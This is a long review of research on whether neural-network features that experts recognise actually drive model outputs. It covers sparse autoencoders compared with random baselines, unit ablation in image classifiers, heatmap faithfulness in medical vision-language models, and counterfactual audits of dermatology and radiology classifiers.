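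When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other autoencoders recovered almost none. But on Gemma's activations, TopK's advantage disappeared, and partly random versions of it again performed nearly as well as the fully trained one. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has or how they are arranged, so the 7% to 9% figure can't serve as an estimate for Gemma. The experiment does show that an autoencoder can reconstruct its data fairly well while missing most of the features that produced it.

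### How random were the baselines?

The soft-frozen baseline may sound more random than it is. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is perpendicular to r and training is free to choose it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random r is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so d can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent in the dictionary starting within 0.8 of a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out a useful partial match.

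Partial learning is probably not the whole explanation, however. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the largest possible match with a feature fell to about 0.31, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

The encoder matters more than the decoder to an expert who looks at top-activating examples, because it determines which examples she sees. The encoder was still trained in both the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen baselines, so the frozen-encoder baseline is the fairer comparison. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. That is still a substantial number of recognizable latents from random patterns, but far fewer than one would expect from the 0.87 figure. The underlying language model was also fully trained, so even a random pattern in its activations could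 pick up something the model had learned.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) tested a completely random dictionary on the larger Gemma 2 9B. The median fuzzing score was 0.55 for the random dictionary and 0.76 for a trained one. Labels assigned at random scored 0.51.

These results allow a rough estimate of the ratio in Bayes' rule. Three quarters of the trained latents scored at least 0.67, while no more than a quarter of the random ones scored above 0.60. If a score of 0.67 counts as recognition, trained latents are at least three times as likely as random ones to be recognizable. With a prior of 0.30, a ratio of 3 would raise the probability to 0.56. But this ratio compares trained dictionaries with random ones, and the model may not use every trained latent.

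Paulo and colleagues also compared how the latents affected the model's output. They steered the model with one latent at a time, adjusting the strength so that each changed the model's predictions by about the same amount. A language model described each effect, and the description was scored by how much more likely a judge rated it after reading the steered text. The descriptions often captured the effects of trained latents in later layers, but they did poorly for trained latents in early layers. Random latents had no interpretable effect, even in late layers.

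Paulo's result seems to conflict with the good editing scores of Korznikov's baselines, but in the editing test a separate training step selected which latents to change together, so a group could succeed even if none of its latents had a clear effect alone. Paulo's result is more relevant to experts' labels, which usually refer to a single latent. The result also indicates that trained dictionaries contain something that random ones lack, even when their average label scores are close. An average can hide a minority of latents that no random dictionary would match.

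### Language models in place of experts

In most of these results, language models wrote and tested the labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about human experts. Paulo and colleagues compared their automated scores with human ratings of how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 texts. The fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings. Labels that people wrote for 100 latents scored 0.75, compared with 0.76 for a language model's labels. Automated scores are therefore a reasonable but imprecise guide to whether a label fits.

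The three researchers who judged Gemma's latents by hand caught many incoherent ones that had passed automated scoring. Experts might likewise reject many of a random network's features, which would make their recognition more informative than these experiments suggest. But the human annotators in the BERT study found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. BERT was a trained model, though, and the annotators only had to find some pattern, whether or not it would mean anything to a specialist.

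For images, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. Some trained latents had clearer themes, but many were ambiguous and the difference was not always sharp. They judged the latents informally by eye, without blinded raters.

None of these studies showed dermatologists or pathologists features from a random network. The colorectal cancer study came closest. The network that grouped its tissue patches had learned nothing about cancer, yet pathologists could describe the clusters and learn to recognize one of them. At least in pathology, a network that hasn't learned about disease can still produce groups of images that an expert will recognize.

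## Do the recognizable units of image classifiers matter to the output?

Researchers have checked fairly directly whether the recognizable features in classifiers of everyday photographs are the ones that matter, by removing units and seeing what the classifier gets wrong. Their answers changed over the years, mostly because each experiment exposed a weakness in the one before.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

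Nobody can ask people to name every unit in a large network, so the first of these experiments used a numerical stand-in. Class selectivity measures how strongly a unit prefers one of the classifier's categories:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on the other classes has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The score is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for one that responds equally to all of them.

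Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set units in three networks to zero one at a time and measured how much each network's error rose. One network read handwritten digits, one sorted small pictures into ten categories, and one sorted photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories.

Highly selective units were no more important than confusing ones. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the ten-category network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warned that trying to understand networks through their highly selective units "may be misleading".

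However, class selectivity is an imperfect substitute for recognizability. A unit that detects fur would respond to dogs, cats and bears, so it would be easy to name but only moderately selective for any one class. Morcos and colleagues say they did not test selectivity for such features. They also judged each unit by its effect on performance over all classes together, which turned out to be the more important limitation.

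### What the average hid

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the test on a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. One of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms.

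With equal numbers of test photographs in each class, the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes in the 365 classes:

Δ = (1/365) Σ Δ_c

Removing any single unit changed overall accuracy by less than a point. But for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Overall accuracy barely reflects such losses because it averages over many classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel part of that.

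The worst-hit of 365 classes will look bad partly by chance, especially with only 200 test photographs per class. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units. This did less damage to the worst-hit class, so picking the worst of many classes does not fully explain the effect.

They also tested whether knowing what a unit detects helps to predict which class depends on it most. They scored each unit by how well it matched each of 1,198 visual concepts, and trained a simple predictor on the scores of units from three copies of the network. For units from two other copies, it picked the right class 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among the 365 classes. This is good evidence that a unit's recognizable content is related to its role, but the prediction was still wrong for most units.

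Zhou's results are consistent with those of Morcos. In Zhou's network too, removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but more damage to the class that suffered most. Similarly, a dermatologist might recognize that a unit in a melanoma classifier detects a rare sign. Removing that unit might hardly change the classifier's accuracy over a thousand moles but still ruin its performance on the ten that have the sign.

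Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance. Suppose units a and b both detect beds, and the classifier outputs "bedroom" whenever a + b is at least 1. On a photograph of a bed, both units have the value 1. Removing either one leaves a total of 1, so the output stays the same, but removing both leaves 0 and changes it. An experimenter who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

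Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on a given class. On average, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made almost no difference.

### Training a network without selective units

Ablation removes a unit from a network that developed with the unit in place. It can't show whether a network had to learn such units to begin with. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

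loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

In a network trained on 200 categories of small photographs, a moderate penalty on selectivity (negative α) reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity (positive α) lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting. In another network, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by roughly two points.

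The penalty could have spread selectivity for a class across a mixture of units, where measuring single units would not reveal it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures and found that these had become less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. This exception complicates the comparison with Zhou's bed unit, which was in the last convolutional layer of its network.

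These results show that a network can be trained to classify well without many class-selective units, but an existing network may still depend on the ones it has. Zhou's experiment is therefore more relevant to questions about a finished network, such as whether a hospital's melanoma classifier uses the skin pattern that dermatologists call pigment network.

A unit's importance can also change during training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, followed a 50-layer network as it learned ImageNet (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, 2023). Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, or pass through the training images. It then fell quickly, though not to zero, in the first three of the network's four blocks of layers.

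Removing the most selective units from those three blocks of the finished network did less damage than removing random ones. Removing selective units early in training did more damage than removing them later, but still less than removing random ones. A strong penalty on selectivity impaired learning if it applied from the start, but made little difference if it began after the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in these blocks are left over from a stage when the network needed them.

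The penalty in that experiment was severe and may have disrupted early training in other ways. A mild penalty had little effect even when applied from the start. Still, the idea of a vestige is a useful warning, because an expert could correctly recognize what a unit detects even though the network no longer relies much on that unit. In the last block, however, selective units remained more important than random ones throughout training.

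### Removing trees and adding doors

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, started from recognizable objects instead of class selectivity. They used software that marks the objects, parts, materials and colors in a photograph, and compared its markings with the places where each unit was most active:

overlap = area where the unit is strongly active and the concept is present / area where either is true

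Each unit was named after the concept it overlapped with most. The matches were loose. A unit needed an overlap of at least 4% to be listed, and one named "airplane" had only 9%. But the name fit better than the overlap suggests, because that unit alone could distinguish airplanes from other objects in a different collection of photographs with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

The classifier sorted the same 365 kinds of place as Zhou's. For ski resorts, the four units that did most damage when removed individually were detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger removals made the division of labor clearer:

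| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Bau and colleagues ranked the units on the training photographs and measured these effects on new ones, so the result doesn't come from choosing units by their test results. But they chose the units by their effect and looked up the names afterwards. Snow and mountains fit ski resorts well. Houses and trees fit too, but they would also fit many other places, and a reader who already knows that the units matter can easily explain why they do.

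Their second experiment avoided this problem by choosing units according to the concept they matched. It used an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, trained on photographs of churches. The team set the 20 units that best matched trees to zero. Across 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows where the trees had been.

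Turning units on also changed the image. When the team forced 20 door units to a high value at one spot on a building, a door usually appeared there, in a size and style that suited the building. The same change at a spot in the sky or on a tree had almost no effect. *GAN Dissection* (2018), an earlier paper on the same method, explains that later layers can suppress a door that doesn't fit its surroundings.

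These results are much stronger evidence than a name alone. The output changed as one would expect from the name, in both directions, and most of the rest of the picture stayed the same. If the 20 tree units had only responded to greenery that usually appears with trees, removing those units should not have eliminated so many trees.

But nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to make trees. Bau and colleagues found something similar in a model that generates pictures of kitchens. A unit labeled "window" predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the model often drew windows when this unit was inactive. Calling it "the unit for windows" would therefore have been misleading, even though it was related to windows.

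The test is also easier to run on a generator than on a classifier. A generator's units help produce the picture, so changing a tree unit can visibly change a tree. Changing a unit in a melanoma classifier changes a probability, and the experimenter has to work out which property of the mole was responsible.

### A curve detector built by hand

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough check of whether a feature's name is accurate. It studied ten units in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, that each appeared to detect curves at a particular orientation. The paper distinguished several claims that the name "curve detector" could imply, including that the units respond to curves themselves and not to something that accompanies them, that they respond to many kinds of curve, and that they have no second function.

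Many of the images that most activated one of the units were clocks, so someone who saw only those might have named it a clock detector. Nick Cammarata therefore sorted by hand more than 800 images from the unit's whole range of activation, without seeing how strongly each had activated it. His categories matched the activations well. The team also drew artificial curves of varying radius, orientation and color. They drew angles as near-misses, and these activated the unit more strongly as their corners became rounder.

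Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation, with responses weighted by size and frequency. The team attributes much of the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, which they found by visualizing what had activated the unit. They may be right, but people are quite likely to see a curve when they are looking for one because a curve detector has fired.

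In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how earlier units for edges and lines combine into units for curves, then set the weights of a new network by hand to do the same. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the author who set the weights did so without looking at the original ones. The new network has about 50,000 parameters, and its curve units responded much like the originals to artificial curves of many sizes and orientations, although they handled colors and textures less well.

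Building this copy required more than recognizing that the units respond to curves, so the copy is excellent evidence that the team understood how the units detect them. It doesn't measure how much InceptionV1's outputs depend on those units, since a detector can work exactly as described and still have little influence on whether the classifier labels an image "clock" or "wheel".

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a test of whether recognizable units matter to the output. If single curve units matter, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective units should reduce it more. If the network instead relies on curves through mixtures of units, removing the best mixture should reduce accuracy more than removing single units. Leavitt and Morcos contrast this with the weak hypothesis that a network should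 contain feature-selective units. Finding one such unit would confirm that hypothesis without showing that the unit affects the output.

A researcher could test a pigment-network unit in the same way, on equally brown moles with and without the mesh. If removing the unit changes both groups' scores equally, the unit's name is probably wrong. If neither group's scores change, the model may not use the unit, or another unit may do the same job.

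### Which latents count as recognizable?

To repeat Morcos's comparison with the latents of a sparse autoencoder, one must first decide which latents are recognizable. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this is difficult.

The experiment covered three types of autoencoder, three vision models and three collections of photographs, which gave 27 combinations. In each combination, the autoencoder was trained on the vision model's activations on the photographs. Labels were scored in the usual way, by how well a language model could use them to predict activations. Because the language model read only text, another model first described 16 patches of each photograph in words. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations on five strongly activating photographs and five random ones.

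| Autoencoder | Share of latents active at once | Variance explained | Average label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

All three types reconstructed the activations well, but their labels predicted the activations only modestly at best. This is partly because of the autoencoders themselves, since one with half of its latents active at once is hardly sparse, and there is little reason to expect each latent to have a simple meaning. The descriptions may also have lost details that a person would have seen in the photographs. In a small check with two latents and 14 photographs, the language model's scores correlated at 0.62 with those of human participants, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

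The label score was not strongly correlated with any of the other common measures of an autoencoder's quality. One of these, the monosemanticity score, is also meant to measure interpretability, by the similarity of the images that activate a latent. The comparison used averages for the 27 combinations, so it doesn't show whether the two scores would pick out the same individual latents. If they don't, two teams could disagree about whether recognizable latents matter more to a model's output simply because they called different latents recognizable. Chiaburu and colleagues did not remove any latents to see what changed, so their results don't show whether even the best-labelled ones affect a classifier's decisions.

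## Do medical-image models use the findings that clinicians recognize?

A classifier can sensibly identify bedrooms by their beds. Medical classifiers are harder to check, because a sign of disease often appears beside something that merely accompanies the disease. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by putting a drain in the chest, and the drain shows up on later X-rays. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every patient with a pneumothorax in the training data also has a drain. A classifier trained on those X-rays can score well by detecting the drain. DeGrave and colleagues mention possible shortcuts in photographs of skin, such as markings on the skin, rulers, clothing and the dark corners in images taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument.

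Researchers have asked clinicians to interpret medical-image models in two ways. In the first, clinicians judge whether a feature or heatmap taken from the model makes medical sense. In the second, a program alters an image until the classifier's output changes, and clinicians then name what changed in the image. The second method gives better evidence about the model, because the clinicians name a difference that came with a change in the output.

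### Heatmaps and radiologists' boxes

Chest X-rays allow a fairly direct test of the first approach because radiologists have already marked the abnormalities in several public collections. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, such as whether the heart is enlarged. A common heatmap for these models shows attention, the weight the model gives each part of the image while it answers. If the bright area covers the heart, a radiologist will probably find the map reassuring.

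Sadanandan and Behzadan compared these maps with the radiologists' markings and with the effect of hiding parts of the image. They divided each X-ray into a grid, usually of 256 squares, covered one square at a time, and calculated

effect of a square = margin with the full image − margin with the square hidden

The margin is how strongly the model prefers its answer. If the heatmap is accurate, hiding its brightest squares should have the largest effects.

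| Model | Rank correlation between attention and effect |
|---|---|
| MedGemma, base version | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in five layers | −0.050 |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in all layers | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 |

The negative correlations are statistically significant but small, so attention was a useless guide to which squares mattered, though it didn't reliably point to the wrong ones. In a second collection of X-rays, the three MedGemma versions had correlations of 0.05 to 0.06, which are also too small to be useful. LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is misleading because the model barely used the image, which left little for a heatmap to explain. Its answers matched the ones it gave from the text alone 99.1% of the time.

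MedGemma's attention also missed the radiologists' boxes. The base version's attention overlapped less with those boxes (0.037) than with boxes that the researchers had moved or placed at random (0.042 to 0.052). However, about 14.8% of the effect of hiding squares of the image fell inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 8.7% of the attention. A radiologist who rejected the model because of its heatmap would therefore have underestimated how much it relied on the right region.

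Sadanandan and Behzadan used two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays as positive controls. Heatmaps from both matched radiologists' outlines significantly better than shuffled heatmaps did, so the overlap tests can detect a match. However, one classifier's heatmap had only 20.9% of its weight inside the outlines, about the same as the 21.4% for the best MedGemma version. They also report no correlations between heatmap and effect for the two classifiers, so the most important test has no matching control.

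Hiding part of an image can itself cause problems. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven heatmap methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. In its example of a malignant tumor, every method designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, so a radiologist might have approved of all of them. The researchers then removed patches of the scans, starting with those each method ranked most important, and measured the area under the classifier's confidence curve. If a heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly and the area should be small.

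| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches excluded from the model's computation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When patches were covered in black, a random order did about as well as the order given by any heatmap. Poolpol and colleagues think this is because the altered scans looked unlike anything the classifier had seen, which would disrupt it wherever the patches were. Excluding patches from the computation instead revealed clear differences between methods that had all highlighted the tumor. The classifier was right on only 57% of scans, so the ranking of methods may not hold for better models. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered their squares with gray and also tried other fills, but none produced a positive correlation for MedGemma.

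Clinicians don't always approve of a model's heatmaps. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, built a classifier that detected a group of muscle diseases in MRI images with 94.8% accuracy. They showed five of its heatmaps to seven radiologists, who complained that the maps were too generic and highlighted areas outside the relevant muscles. Five radiologists said they distrusted the model, and the other two said they tended to distrust it.

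A test on the model supported the radiologists' poor opinion of the maps. The researchers gradually blurred each image twice, starting once with the regions the heatmap ranked highest and once with those it ranked lowest. They scored the difference on a scale from −1 to 1, on which a good heatmap would score well above zero. The average was 0.002, although single images ranged from about −0.8 to 0.7. The radiologists were therefore right to distrust the maps, but this is little evidence about the classifier, because a map that doesn't reflect what a model uses isn't a good reason to either accept or reject the model.

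### Two versions of the same mole

DeGrave and colleagues audited five skin-lesion classifiers: the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, the academic models DeepDerm and ModelDerm, and SIIM-ISIC, a smaller model based on the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. All five had to distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it.

For each classifier, the team trained one image generator on dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument, and another on ordinary clinical photographs. Given a picture of a mole, each generator produced two new versions, one that the classifier classified as benign and one as malignant. Training rewarded the generator for making realistic pictures, for getting the requested output from the classifier, and for staying close enough to the original picture that the original could be approximately recovered from the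 new version.

An earlier version of this technique assessed realism by comparing each generated picture with real pictures that had received the same prediction. This could train the generator to copy anything those pictures had in common. If the pictures classified as malignant often contained a ruler, the generator might add rulers even though the classifier didn't use them. DeGrave and colleagues compared the generated pictures with real ones regardless of their predictions, so the generator was less likely to make irrelevant changes. They also compared the two generated versions with each other rather than with the original. If the generator slightly blurred every picture, the blur would be in both versions and wouldn't be mistaken for a reason for the classifier's decision.

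Two dermatologists discarded pictures with obvious flaws. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs that had usable pairs for all five classifiers, or 960 pairs. The dermatologists examined the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier each pair was for or which version that classifier had called malignant. They first said which version looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After each had done 100 pairs, the team turned their descriptions into a list of standard terms but still let them add new ones.

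| What differed between the versions | How it affected the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Usually toward malignant, in all five | Yes |
| Atypical pigment network | Toward malignant in three, on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Darker surrounding skin | Toward malignant, on clinical photographs | Not an established sign |
| Pinker background | Direction depended on the classifier | Not an established sign |
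| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually toward benign on dermoscopic images | Not an established sign |

The dermatologists noticed a darker lesion in most pairs, more often than any other difference. The second row is close to the label "pigment network" and includes the word "atypical", which matters for diagnosis. This is some evidence that three real classifiers respond to a structure that a dermatologist would want them to use. The same audit found that classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion and the color balance of the picture.

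This study used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each classifier agreed with each dermatologist on which version looked more malignant. The kappas were generally positive, but ModelDerm's were negative on dermoscopic images, which were absent from its training data. On those images, the version it classified as malignant tended to be the one the dermatologists thought looked safer. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists, even though some of the other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with experts about appearances was a poor guide to performance.

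A model can also make a wrong diagnosis for a reason that clinicians recognize. In one case, Scanoma mistook a benign mole for melanoma partly because of an atypical network and dark pigment. The dermatologists on the team said the mole worried them for the same reason and they would have biopsied it.

### Checking the dermatologists' words

The dermatologists' descriptions suggested a test that didn't need the generator. They had noted pinker backgrounds, which could be a sign of inflamed skin, but the pinkness often affected the whole picture evenly, as a change of lighting would. The team therefore shifted the colors of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a simple calculation and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, which matched the pattern in the dermatologists' notes. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's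 output, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that color balance affects these classifiers, which would be a serious fault in an app that people use with different phones and lighting.

The team had no equivalent test for pigment networks, because it could not reliably add or remove one without altering something else. The pigment-network result therefore depends on pairs of images in which several things may have changed together. Suppose the malignant version of a mole is darker and has a more irregular network, and the classifier's score rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Separating the two changes would require one version that is only darker and another that only has the more irregular network. If these scored 0.8 and 0.2, the classifier would be responding to darkness alone.

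How often dermatologists mention a difference is also an imperfect measure of how much it affects the classifier's score. They will mention an obvious change more often than a subtle one, even if the subtle one moves the score further. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that the audit provides little evidence about features that rarely appear in the images. For example, ink on the skin might strongly affect a classifier's score, but the dermatologists would have had little chance to notice this if few of the 192 photographs contained ink.

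### One change at a time

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried to separate the changes before experts saw them. Their image generator had many internal settings, each altering some aspect of the picture. They raised and lowered one setting at a time and recorded how the classifier's output changed. They ranked the settings by how often each one changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15, and excluded any that shifted it in opposite directions in different pictures.

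They did this for eight tasks, using photographs of the outside of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. A panel that included engineers, social scientists, an ophthalmologist and a chest radiologist then discussed the results.

| Change in the picture | Prediction that became more likely | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Spokes in the lens of the eye | Cataract | Known sign |
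| Enlarged left ventricle of the heart | Abnormal chest X-ray | Known sign |
| Wider veins in the retina | Smoker | Known association |
| Thicker eyeliner | Low hemoglobin | Probable confounder |
| Darker X-ray | Abnormal chest X-ray | Probable confounder |
| Paler edge of the eyelid | Poorly controlled blood sugar | Possible new finding |

Cataracts and enlarged hearts served as positive controls. Doctors define these conditions partly by visible signs, so a method that failed to find those signs in a good classifier would be suspect.

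Experts can help explain why a classifier uses a confounder, as well as name it. Anybody can recognize eyeliner, but it takes some medical knowledge to connect it with low hemoglobin, which is common among women of reproductive age. The eyeliner setting also raised the classifier's estimate that the person was female. Similarly, an engineer could see that an X-ray had become darker. (The study describes these images as underexposed in its abstract but overexposed in its results.) The panel suggested that the classifier had picked up a difference between standard X-rays and those taken with portable machines. Portable X-rays vary more in exposure, and hospitals often use them for sicker patients.

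But experts can also find explanations too easily. When the classifier predicted patients' race from chest X-rays, a higher collarbone made it less likely to predict that a patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite, because high collarbones are associated with X-rays taken at the bedside and Black patients have higher rates of hospitalization. The panel then suggested that the training data might contain an unusual mix of patients. That may be true, but an explanation that experts propose only after their first expectation fails needs a separate test.

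Lang and colleagues state that their method "was not designed to assess causality", but there are two causal questions here. The first is whether a visible attribute affects the classifier's prediction. Changing the eyeliner and running the classifier again gives fairly direct evidence that thicker eyeliner raises its prediction of low hemoglobin. The second is how the attribute is related to the patient's condition. Makeup doesn't cause anemia, and nobody knows yet whether diabetes makes the edge of the eyelid paler. The panel's interpretations of how such attributes relate to disease are hypotheses for medical research.

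### What the image generator can distort

Even answering the first causal question requires a generator that changes only what it appears to change. A generator learns from real photographs, so it may change features together if they usually occur together. In DeGrave's audit, darker surrounding skin made several classifiers more likely to predict malignancy, especially SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on pictures of light skin. The generator could not separate skin tone from lighting, so the audit can't show whether the classifier responds to darker skin or dimmer lighting. Either would be worrying, but they call for different remedies.

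More troublingly, the classifier may respond to changes that nobody can see. Noise too faint for people to notice made a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's stomach, and a generator might learn to change a classifier's output in a similar way. The clinician would then wrongly attribute the effect to the visible changes. DeGrave's color test avoids this problem because it didn't use the generator. The team also retrained generators and found that the same attributes varied between the benign and malignant versions, which makes it less likely that the results were quirks of a single generator.

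Lang and colleagues say their image generator suits pictures with standard framing, such as X-rays, but can work poorly on clinical photographs of skin, where the background, distance and lighting vary. A large change to one of the generator's settings can also produce an unrealistic image.

The experts could see some of the changes in Lang's study in an animation but could not clearly describe or explain them. If researchers had consulted the experts before testing whether these changes affected the classifier, they might have discarded them as uninterpretable. Because the researchers already knew about the effect, the unnamed changes remained findings that somebody could investigate.

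### Sparse features in radiology and pathology

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders usually label the latents before anyone knows whether they affect the output. In medical models, a language model has often done the labeling. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* selected 100 latents from each of two image models, choosing those whose top CT and MRI examples were most consistent, and used MedGemma to describe them. A separate MedGemma judge was then given the images and chose among five descriptions. It picked the right one for 83 latents from one model and 70 from the other, compared with 20 expected by chance.

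That is a good result for the descriptions, but the four wrong options came from other, randomly chosen latents, so some may have described a different part of the body. The 100 latents were also a favorable selection from dictionaries of 8,192. No clinicians checked the labels, and the study did not steer or ablate latents to see whether a diagnosis changed.

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They had GPT-4o label nearly all of its autoencoder's 16,384 latents and tested whether the labels matched the latents' effects. GPT-4o saw only the text that accompanied the X-rays, because the researchers doubted that it could read the images reliably. In a detection test, only 288 labels (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored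 below 0.5, the level the researchers give for guessing.

They then steered MAIRA-2 with some of the best-labelled latents while it wrote reports for 7,906 X-ray studies. Another language model compared these reports with unsteered ones and scored changes related to the label separately from all other changes. Steering usually produced more unrelated changes than related ones. Even for the most successful latent, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way and no other. About 35% of reports did not change noticeably.

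One latent had the label "pleural effusions", which are collections of fluid around the lungs. Steering with it added a small effusion to one report, as intended, but also changed the description of a nearby shadow. Another latent had a label about notifying someone of findings by telephone, with an F1 score of 0.86. In one report, steering with it added a collapsed lung and a second effusion, but no mention of a telephone call.

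These failures don't necessarily mean the labels were wrong, since a latent can detect a phrase without making the model write it. The researchers also used the same steering strength throughout, which may have been too much for some latents and too little for others. And if a report already mentions effusions on both sides, adding more of the same concept should change nothing. Still, a hospital that used these labels to steer what the model writes would often introduce errors unrelated to the label.

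In pathology, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) worked without labels in *EXPOSE*. They had images of the same 8,141 prostate tissue samples from two scanning setups, so they could train a simple classifier to identify the setup from the latents. They then zeroed the latents that best distinguished the setups and trained another classifier on the rest to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

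| Latents set to zero, out of 3,840 | Area under the curve, familiar setups | Area under the curve, unfamiliar setups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 60.9% |
| 256 | 69.6% | 61.0% |
| 3,500 | 69.2% | 62.2% |

The gains are small, and on one of the four unfamiliar setups the predictor did worse than with the original activations, whichever latents the team removed. But the approach is sensible, because the records show which scanner produced each image even if no pathologist could tell. Since the team retrained the predictor, the experiment doesn't show how much an existing predictor relied on the removed latents. Witte and colleagues leave review by expert pathologists to future work.

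An explanation written in a pathologist's terms can still be wrong. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, used a vision-language model to explain tissue-slide classifiers in terms drawn from a bank of tissue descriptions. They checked whether the explanations included tissue patterns already known to be relevant. A dense method did no better than a random baseline, while a sparse one recovered a substantial share of the known patterns. Both methods used the same kind of vocabulary, so a reader could not have told from the terms alone which explanations to believe.

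*SCALE* combines sparse autoencoders with the second order of work. It first finds a latent associated with a target diagnosis. It then increases that latent in the parts of the slide where the classifier's attention is highest, and an image generator redraws the tissue to match. The original classifier then scores the redrawn slide. A similar experiment would help show whether the colorectal survival model responds to tumor cells lying beside fat.

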